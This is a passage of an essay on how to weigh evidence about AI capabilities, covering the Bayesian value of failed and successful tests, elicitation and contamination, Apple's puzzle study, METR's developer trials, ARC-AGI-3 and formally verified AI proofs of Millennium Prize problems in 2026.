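One success shows that a system can do a task, provided the result is correct and the system didn't look up or remember the answer. A failure shows only that the system didn't do the task under that test's conditions. It may lack the ability, but the testers may also have worded the task badly, stopped too early or withheld a tool it needed. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out what a system can do, and poor elicitation can hide an ability completely.

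A critic who claims that a system cannot do something has to support that claim with more than a list of failures. Failures are still some evidence, and a judge can estimate roughly how much.

### What a failure is worth

To argue from ignorance is to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Textbooks have called this a fallacy since John Locke's time. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two examples. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a terrible argument, but "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" can be a good one. Both rest on an absence of evidence. The difference is that a proper drug trial would probably turn up side effects if there were any, whereas nobody knows how to run a trial for ghosts,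 and most people think ghosts very unlikely to begin with.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had already argued that many arguments from ignorance are ordinary inductive reasoning, some strong and some weak. An argument's strength depends on the prior and on the sensitivity of the test, the probability that the test will reveal the thing if it is there. Some philosophers say that the believer in ghosts is illegitimately shifting the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply, I think rightly, that this labels the mistake without explaining why the missing evidence is a bad reason in this case and a good one in the case of the drug.

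The same reasoning applies to gaps in a record. Suppose you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and she tells you he hasn't said no. You can expect him if everyone has answered her email, but you have learned nothing if nobody has. Bloom's website was a record of this kind, and Weil treated it as if Bloom had read everything.

Suppose a judge gives a prior of 50 per cent to the claim that a model can find a certain kind of software bug. Testers make three independent attempts to get it to do so, and all three fail. If the model has the ability, each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of bringing it out, so the probability of three failures was 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. If the model lacks the ability, three failures were certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.343, and the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent. The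 failures are real evidence against the claim, but they fall far short of showing that the model cannot find the bug.

| Chance that one attempt reveals an existing ability | Probability of the ability after 1 failure | After 3 failures | After 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 46% | 37% |
| 30% | 41% | 26% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

A single failure on a very sensitive test is stronger evidence of inability than six failures on the test in the middle row. The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers used one bad prompt three times, they have effectively made one attempt, and the probability is still 41 per cent.

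The main weakness of this method is that testers rarely know how sensitive a test is. They can at least give the test to people who certainly have the ability, under the same time limits and with the same tools. If those people also fail, the test cannot show that anyone lacks the ability.

### What a success is worth

Successes can mislead too, most often because the model learned from internet text that included the test's questions and answers. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found a hint of this in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models did worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants did better on the 2025 ones. Easier questions should have raised the models' scores too, so the models may have seen the 2024 answers in training.

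A reader might start out thinking that a model is 50 per cent likely to have an ability, and that a model with the ability would pass a test 90 per cent of the time. If leaked answers let a model without the ability pass 30 per cent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability to only 75 per cent. If the testers write new questions, so that a model without the ability passes 2 per cent of the time, the ratio is 45 and a pass raises the probability to 98 per cent. Passing the leaked test again adds very little, because the same leak would explain every pass.

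On the leaked test, the judge would learn more from a failure than from a success. A model with the ability fails it 10 per cent of the time and one without it fails 70 per cent of the time, so a failure lowers the probability to about 13 per cent. Hahn and colleagues give a general rule: with a prior of 50 per cent and a test that does better than chance, a success is more convincing than a failure when the test's selectivity, its chance of correctly coming out negative when the ability is absent, is higher than its sensitivity. The familiar idea that successes outweigh failures therefore holds for a fresh, difficult test with mediocre elicitation, but not for an easy test whose answers are widely available online.

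Selected examples cause a similar problem. Suppose a company runs its model 20 times and publishes the best result. If a model without the ability would succeed by luck one time in ten, it has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 runs, so the published success should raise a reader's confidence that the model has the ability from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent. If luck would produce a success only one time in a thousand, that confidence should rise to 98 per cent. A correct proof of a hard theorem is much closer to the second case, which is why OpenAI's unit distance proof was convincing even though it came from a run over a whole collection of problems.

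### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published experiments with four puzzles. They wanted a test that leaked answers wouldn't spoil and whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

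The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size of puzzle, and gave Claude and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that size the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy barely improved when the models were given the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

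Critics of AI treated the paper as proof that the models don't reason. Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were mostly at fault. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the researchers had set such puzzles and counted the models as failing them. A test that nobody can pass has a sensitivity of zero, and models with and without the ability both fail it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so those failures are no evidence either way.

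Lawsen's other objection was that a full answer could exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens a move, listing every move for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well short of any limit, and suggests that they were cutting their answers short to avoid excessive length.

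In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that lack of space can't explain the remaining failures. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also raised the leaked-answer objection against the short program, saying it is so well known that the models had probably seen it in training.

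*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument about length by asking another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer could be too long. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have solutions, it succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for the three-pair puzzles. Apple's findings therefore held up for the disks but not for the boats, so promoters who dismissed the whole paper and critics who generalised from it were both partly wrong.

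A small error rate can produce what looks like a hard limit on the number of disks a model can handle. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve the puzzle with eight disks about 8 per cent of the time and with ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. Errors at a constant rate can't fully explain the sudden collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

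It also suggests a remedy, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) put into practice that November in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system asks a language model for each move separately, and repeats the request until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. If each answer is right 99 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, requiring a four-vote lead produces a wrong move about once in 96 million moves. The system completed a Tower of Hanoi of over a million moves without error, and relatively small models without special reasoning training were enough.

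The objection that this is cheating, because people divided the task into single moves and built the voting around the model, is fair if the claim is about what a model can do unaided in one answer. Apple's result for the early-2025 models on that claim still stands. But the objection doesn't help a critic who cited Apple's paper to show that systems built from language models can't carry out long procedures, because Apple hadn't tested that claim and it was false within five months.

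### METR's trials of coding tools

The METR trial that seemed to show AI slowing programmers down is harder to dismiss as a badly designed test. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks were assigned at random to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

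The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent. The result is troubling for anyone who relies on testimonials, because these were skilled people describing their own work.

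Poor elicitation might explain the slowdown if the programmers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They couldn't rule out a different elicitation problem, that the programmers used very little computing power and that better prompting or more attempts might have made the AI more reliable.

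The paper found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions the programmers accepted less than 44 per cent of the time. Those conditions don't hold for a beginner, or for someone starting a small program from scratch, and the paper warns against extending the result to them or to future models. METR (2025) says its staff began with the headline "AI Slows Down Developers" and kept adding context because they expected people to overgeneralise.

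METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, broke down because programmers avoided working without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants told METR that they were not submitting some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

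Holding tasks back from a trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Seven take two hours each with or without AI, and three take two hours each with AI and 20 by hand. All ten would take 74 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 73 per cent. If the programmer holds back the last three, the trial records no saving. As the tools become more useful, more tasks are held back, so the trial becomes less able to detect the saving as it grows.

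The second trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also taken part in the first, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was a 4 per cent cut, with an interval that also included zero. Neither group showed a statistically clear speedup, but reporting only that would be misleading, because METR thinks the missing programmers and tasks make both estimates understate the speedup. METR believes AI tools probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

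The alternatives to a trial have the opposite bias. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for low-value jobs that they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the gain in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged themselves. Seven people reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR examined the work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

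Records of actual work avoid the problem of self-report, though they raise others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It found that the tools made coding more productive, but only part of the gain turned into more software. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, colleagues spent longer reviewing code and sent more of it back. So AI can speed up coding at a firm but have little or no effect on how quickly the firm releases software.

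In late 2026, the 19 per cent slowdown is still good evidence about experienced people using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. Citing it as a finding about current tools means relying on a measurement that METR itself has tried to replace.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC tests are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The first version, from 2019, consists of visual puzzles, and most AI systems stayed below 20 per cent on it for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The third version, released in March 2026, uses interactive games that the player has to explore to find out how they work and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, explains that the score compares how many actions a system needs with how many people need, so a system that finishes a game but wastes many actions gets little credit.

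At the launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. The human results showed that the games were solvable, unlike some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles, so the models' failures were informative. A critic could fairly say that those models couldn't yet learn unfamiliar games efficiently in the setup provided.

Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a run verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the details in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, so a promoter of either company could claim the lead.

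The 30-point gap shows how much elicitation can change a score. A judge who had seen only the standard run would have concluded that Astra fell well short of a perfect score, which is wrong when the model runs in a setup that suits it. The standard setup is fairer for comparing two companies' models because both work under the same conditions. The adapted run is better evidence that a system can do the task at all, provided that "system" includes the setup. A customer who uses the model without that setup has no reason to expect the higher score.

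Training on similar games is a bigger worry here than leaked answers. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully made earlier versions became vulnerable as developers' training data began to target them. Such training could make a model good at ARC games without making it equally good at unfamiliar tasks in general. The scores alone can't distinguish this effect from general ability. Testing models on games in a quite different style, which no developer had seen, would help.

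In either case, a critic was not justified in taking the March scores as a sign of what AI would be unable to do for years, because those scores covered only a few models in one month. A judge who wanted to know about November's models had to wait for someone to test them or find a reason, independent of the scores, to think the obstacle would last.

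## What stated reasons are worth

Until the right test exists, a judge has to work with the reasons people give in papers, columns, posts and sometimes a single confident sentence. A judge can learn far more from good reasons than from a speaker's reputation, provided the judge can see what the reasons are and whether they are sound.

### Reasoning transparency

Reasoning transparency means showing what a conclusion is based on and how confident the author is in each part. Muehlhauser (2017) set out the idea in a guide for Open Philanthropy. He argues that the reader of an analysis wants to know "How should I update my view in response to this?" Scientific papers often make that hard to answer, because they may cite a whole book without a page number, and many don't show how confident the authors are in each claim.

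He makes three main recommendations:

- Open with a summary that links each conclusion to the passage arguing for it.
- Indicate which considerations matter most to the conclusions.
- For each major claim, state how confident you are and what kind of support you have.

He also recommends giving page numbers, data, archived copies of sources and notes of conversations where possible.

The advice about kinds of support is probably the most useful to a judge. Muehlhauser distinguishes, for example, between studying a paper carefully and skimming it, and between expert opinion the writer can assess and expert opinion the writer can't. He accepts even a vague impression if the writer labels it as one, and he approvingly quotes a reviewer who admits spending less than an hour on a review. In his own report on consciousness, he warned readers not to mistake his four main assumptions for findings,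 because he held them before he began.

Take the bare claim "AI makes programmers three times as fast". A columnist who believed something like it could write this instead, with percentages invented here for illustration:

> I'm about 85 per cent confident that the AI tools of early 2026 save experienced programmers time, but only 10 per cent confident that they make them three times as fast. My main evidence is METR's second trial. Its ten returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, though the confidence interval included zero, and METR thinks the true saving was larger because people held back tasks. I've read METR's summary but not its data. The "three times" figure comes from a survey of workers' own estimates, which I give little weight because programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. I use these tools every day and liked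 them before I looked into this. I would change my mind if a trial in which nobody could hold back tasks found no saving.

This version is much less quotable and gives an opponent more to attack. Some readers will trust it less than the bare claim because it states its weaknesses, but the bare claim has the same weaknesses and omits them. A critic who writes "AI slows programmers down" should also state that claim's weaknesses, starting with the fact that the evidence comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools.

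Full transparency takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a report by the charity evaluator GiveWell with 125 endnotes, and he doesn't think most analysts should go that far. A columnist can reasonably leave a lot out, but a company announcing a historic result has much less excuse for doing so.

### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that a speaker's standing stops mattering once you have their full argument. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But when two people lay out their complete arguments, you should go by the arguments.

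His explanation is causal. If a claim is true, good arguments for it are more likely to exist, and good arguments persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence of the truth only because it is evidence of good arguments, and someone who already has the arguments learns nothing more from the belief. In symbols:

P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument)

Once the argument is known, it "screens off" the speaker, meaning that the speaker's standing is no further evidence for or against the claim (its likelihood ratio is 1). Statisticians call this conditional independence.

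Suppose a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true before anyone considers the arguments. Strong arguments exist for 90 per cent of true claims of this kind and 10 per cent of false ones. An expert endorses 80 per cent of strong arguments and 20 per cent of weak ones. A layperson who reads the arguments is worse at telling them apart, and is convinced by 70 per cent of the strong ones and 40 per cent of the weak ones.

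| What the judge has | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| The expert's endorsement only | 74% |
| An argument the judge can tell is strong | 90% |
| The same, plus the expert's endorsement | 90% |
| An argument that a layperson finds convincing | 61% |
| The same, plus the expert's endorsement | 80% |

An expert's endorsement helps a layperson a lot, though it adds nothing for a judge who can recognise a strong argument. Yudkowsky's equation is correct, but it assumes that the judge fully knows the argument, which is rarely true of the people who most need help. He accepted this, writing that nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence that an argument leaves out, and because judging a single step may take decades of experience.

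The equation also assumes that the expert has no relevant evidence besides the argument. An engineer who has spent a month with an unreleased model may write a weak essay about it and still be worth listening to.

### How a source and its evidence combine

Much of what a judge hears about AI is a report of evidence rather than the evidence itself. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, model this by adding a second unknown, whether the source is reliable:

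P(report | claim) = P(report | claim, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | claim, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same formula gives the probability of the report if the claim is false. Dividing the probability if the claim is true by this number gives the report's likelihood ratio.

Suppose a judge thinks a company is 60 per cent likely to be a reliable source. If it is unreliable, it reports good news half the time, whatever the truth. The company reports a test result that a model with the ability would produce 99 per cent of the time and a model without it 1 per cent of the time. Seeing the test directly would raise the judge's confidence that the model has the ability from 50 to 99 per cent, but the company's report alone raises it only to 79 per cent. Even if the company reported conclusive evidence, the judge's confidence would reach only 80 per cent.

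A more reliable source can raise the judge's confidence above that ceiling, which more impressive reports can't do. If the judge thought the company 95 per cent likely to be reliable, the original report would raise their confidence to 97 per cent. The company could also publish the evidence, so the judge no longer depends on its word.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason roughly like this. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which, for example, Dave argues that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. He read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Both the source and the number of experiments mattered, and strong evidence from a good source got especially high ratings, as the model predicts. The source had a larger effect than the jump from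 one experiment to fifty, which is reasonable because the experiments described in a circular email may never have happened.

### Reasons people can't give, and reasons that only sound good

Skilled people know more than they can put into words. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman recalls describing a research problem to a famous colleague, who identified the necessary conditions in one conversation. Friedman and his adviser had taken several months to find them. Friedman attributes this to intuition his colleague had developed over many years, rather than to rapid formal deduction.

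It makes more sense to treat an opinion given without reasons as a report from a source than to ignore it, because ignoring all such opinions would throw away advice like this. A judge can estimate the source's reliability from how the person's earlier hunches turned out. Muehlhauser advises writers to admit it when their reasons won't fit on the page. He quotes an author who warned that he didn't expect to be very convincing because his view rested on many undocumented conversations. But people with no good reasons can give the same warning.

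An argument can also sound right and be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The supposed proof rests on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and the assertion that neither factor is negative in that range. The claim is true, but the proof is invalid. At *x* = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

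A hurried reader could easily accept that proof, because it is short, looks professional and reaches a true conclusion. The danger is greater with a skilled arguer. If someone could convince you of a claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false, then being convinced should raise your probability that the claim is true from 50 to only 53 per cent.

Trying *x* = 0 takes a few seconds, and a judge can often make a similar check without understanding the whole argument. But spot checks miss many mistakes. If one step in a 20-step proof is wrong and you check five steps at random, you will miss it three times out of four.

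### What formal verification does

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever submitted a paper in that form. Formal verification makes the definition practical. A person or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks it.

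A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, like any software. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

Lean code can still mislead people. An author could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, or cover a gap with the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore requires that the whole project, including the file with the main theorem, compiles without errors and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

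A proof that passes these checks establishes the formal statement in the code. Somebody still has to read that statement and decide whether it matches the claim the author announced. This is much less work than checking the proof, because a statement of a few lines can have a proof of several million lines.

Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He is right about anyone who hasn't followed the proof. But Lean is an unusually good authority, because its kernel has no stake in the result and strangers can run the same check on their own computers. In Hahn and colleagues' model, the probability that such a source is reliable is close to 1.

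### Three announcements in autumn 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize problems. Between September and November 2026, AI companies or their staff announced results on three of them. Outsiders could check much more of some results than of others.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes | Yang–Mills existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 20 November, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | 8 September, by OpenAI | 26 October, by OpenAI |
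| Lean code public | The same day | With the announcement | 10 November |
| Written account public | A four-page note, the same day | 166 pages, with the announcement | 1,147 pages, about a month later |
| Main open dispute | None about correctness | Whether the paper matches the code, and whether this was the problem experts meant | Whether the theorem meets the official terms |

### Riemann: a proof anyone could run

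Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, have real part 1/2. Alpöge's proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that much code, but the formal statement is short. It requires every *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0 to have real part 1/2, leaving aside the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function is infinite.

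Alpöge didn't write that statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it 20 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit a proof that didn't yet exist.

Dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib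 communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the result, and the organisations behind the two projects, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the announcement.

Releasing the code was evidence for the proof even before anyone had finished compiling it. People have announced many false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so a judge should have started with a very low prior. But someone who publishes code that strangers can run expects them to expose any failure within hours, so people with bad proofs seldom publish such code.

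On the day of the announcement, one critic claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw. The journalist Jesse Singal (2026) reports that accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers spread the claim, as did Gary Marcus, a well-known academic critic of AI. Singal attributes much of the claim's success to an audience that was ready to hear doubts. On 23 November, two days after the joint statement, the critic wrote that the code did not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

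By then, an objection of that kind could succeed only by identifying an illegitimate axiom, an error that several independent checkers had all missed, or a difference between Alpöge's theorem and Mathlib's statement. People had already looked for all three. The refutation failed, and all those reposts counted as only one piece of evidence.

Singal later investigated the critic's qualifications and found good reasons for distrust. Those reasons would have helped a reader on the first afternoon, when few people had anything better to go on. By the time Singal published them, the checks had already shown that the 23 November objection was wrong, as it would have been if a famous number theorist had made it.

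The Clay Institute's website still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November. This is not evidence against the proof, because the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A critic who cited that label would be making the same mistake Weil made with the word "open" on Bloom's list.

### Navier–Stokes: the code and the paper differ

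The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is whether they can "blow up", meaning that the speed of the flow becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI's model proved that they can, at least when a suitable external force acts on the fluid.

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in Lean is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. The paper's argument relies on an infinite sum of terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, while the Lean code uses a fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own model, about that lemma, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes, so OpenAI could have run the same check before publishing.

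Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is true, because Lean verified it. They object that Lean has not checked the paper, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. A mathematician who borrows the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives is relying on an argument that no machine has verified. OpenAI replied, according to Hindustan Times, that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is quite possible and would explain the mismatch, but it wouldn't verify the written proof.

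They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into code is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which Turing proved that no program can solve. But Turing's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. Experts can likewise compare a particular paper with its code line by line, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

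A separate dispute is about whether OpenAI answered the right question. Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that option C of the official problem allows an external force, so the proof meets the published terms. But most specialists had been looking for a blow-up without one. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, concluded that the prize problem is settled but the main one is not. Lean can't resolve this dispute, because the disagreement is over which theorem was worth proving.

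Verification also doesn't guarantee that anybody understands the result. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. That hardly matters to someone who wants to know what the model can do, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes AI will advance the study of fluids.

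### Yang–Mills: from secrecy to a dispute about terms

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and half of the prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics. When OpenAI announced such a proof, outsiders had no way to check it. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that he couldn't even tell exactly what the company was claiming.

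On 10 November the committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that it held back the written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand". OpenAI's own mathematics advisers had called for immediate release. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) reports that after further criticism the committee published all 1,147 pages, about a month after the announcement.

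The secrecy turned out to be poor evidence that the proof was false, but it did stop outsiders from assessing the proof. Once the code appeared, they raised a serious objection within a day. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit pointed to a sentence in the official problem description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten that excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. A proof of weak existence shows that some sequence of approximations has a limit, but doesn't show enough about what that limit is like. Woit argues that OpenAI has proved only weak existence.

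The authorities seem to favor the other side. Jaffe sits on the committee, which judged that the proof had cleared the existence half of the problem, and Witten called it a "very important milestone". Screening off helps only partly here. Anybody can read the sentence that Woit quotes, so we don't need to rely on his standing to know that the exclusion exists. Whether the theorem falls under the exclusion is a technical question, and a judge who can't read the formal statement still has to consider who is speaking. For now, it is reasonable to believe that OpenAI's model proved a real theorem about Yang–Mills theory, and that its claim to half of a Millennium problem is in doubt.

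OpenAI also announced a rigorous construction of the theory of the strong force and a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics. These larger claims are weaker still. Woit describes the committee's assessments of them as highly incomplete and notes that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model.

### How much of the work the machine did

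Once a proof is verified, we don't need its author's reputation to judge whether the theorem is true. But reputation still matters for judging who or what found the proof, and a capability claim depends on that. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis would compile even if Alpöge had thought of every step himself.

The public evidence on this point is mostly testimony. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He works for Anthropic, which was about to list its shares, but his account is plausible because someone who hasn't mastered the surrounding mathematics is unlikely to have produced the whole proof alone. His account leaves open how much he contributed earlier, for example by choosing the approach or noticing when Claude had gone wrong.

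There is more evidence about Navier–Stokes, because rivals have published competing accounts. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, reports general agreement that everything built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, also using AI, announced solutions to three closely related problems the night before OpenAI's announcement. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* adds that OpenAI started its effort, which used 10,000 agents, after hearing rumours that Anthropic had made progress. The claim that AI solved Navier–Stokes from scratch is therefore false, but there is good support for the claim that AI completed a proof using an approach people had begun, which is still a remarkable capability claim.

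Outsiders can rerun the proofs, but not the process that led to them. To judge what the models contributed, outsiders would need the prompts, the failed attempts and a record of what people suggested. Epoch AI's August test of 68 Erdős conjectures is better evidence on this point than any of the three famous results, because people outside the AI companies chose the problems, fixed the budget and counted the failures.

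## What a speaker's interests tell you

Levent Alpöge has a stake in Anthropic's success, so it is reasonable to believe his account of Claude's part in the Riemann proof less firmly than the same account from someone with nothing to gain, though his stake doesn't make the account false.

### Explaining an error before finding one

People make a circumstantial ad hominem when they reject a claim because of the speaker's employer, investments, career or other circumstances. Examples are "Of course Anthropic says its model is powerful, it sells the thing" and "She only says AI is useless because she has a book out", if the person saying so thinks it settles the matter.

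The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a belief by where it came from, whoever holds it now. Dismissing worries about AI because they first appeared in science fiction is an example, since people may have found better reasons for them later. The origin does matter if nobody has any other reason for the belief.

In an essay of the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a related habit, assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he became so silly. Lewis invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man, and Bulver learns that there is no need to refute an opponent. Lewis objected that you have to show that someone is wrong before you explain how he came to be wrong.

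C. S. Lewis gave the example of a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a lot of money in the bank. If you suspect wishful thinking, you can find out whether he's right only by doing the sum yourself, not by studying his psychology. It's worth asking what led him astray only if you get a different total.

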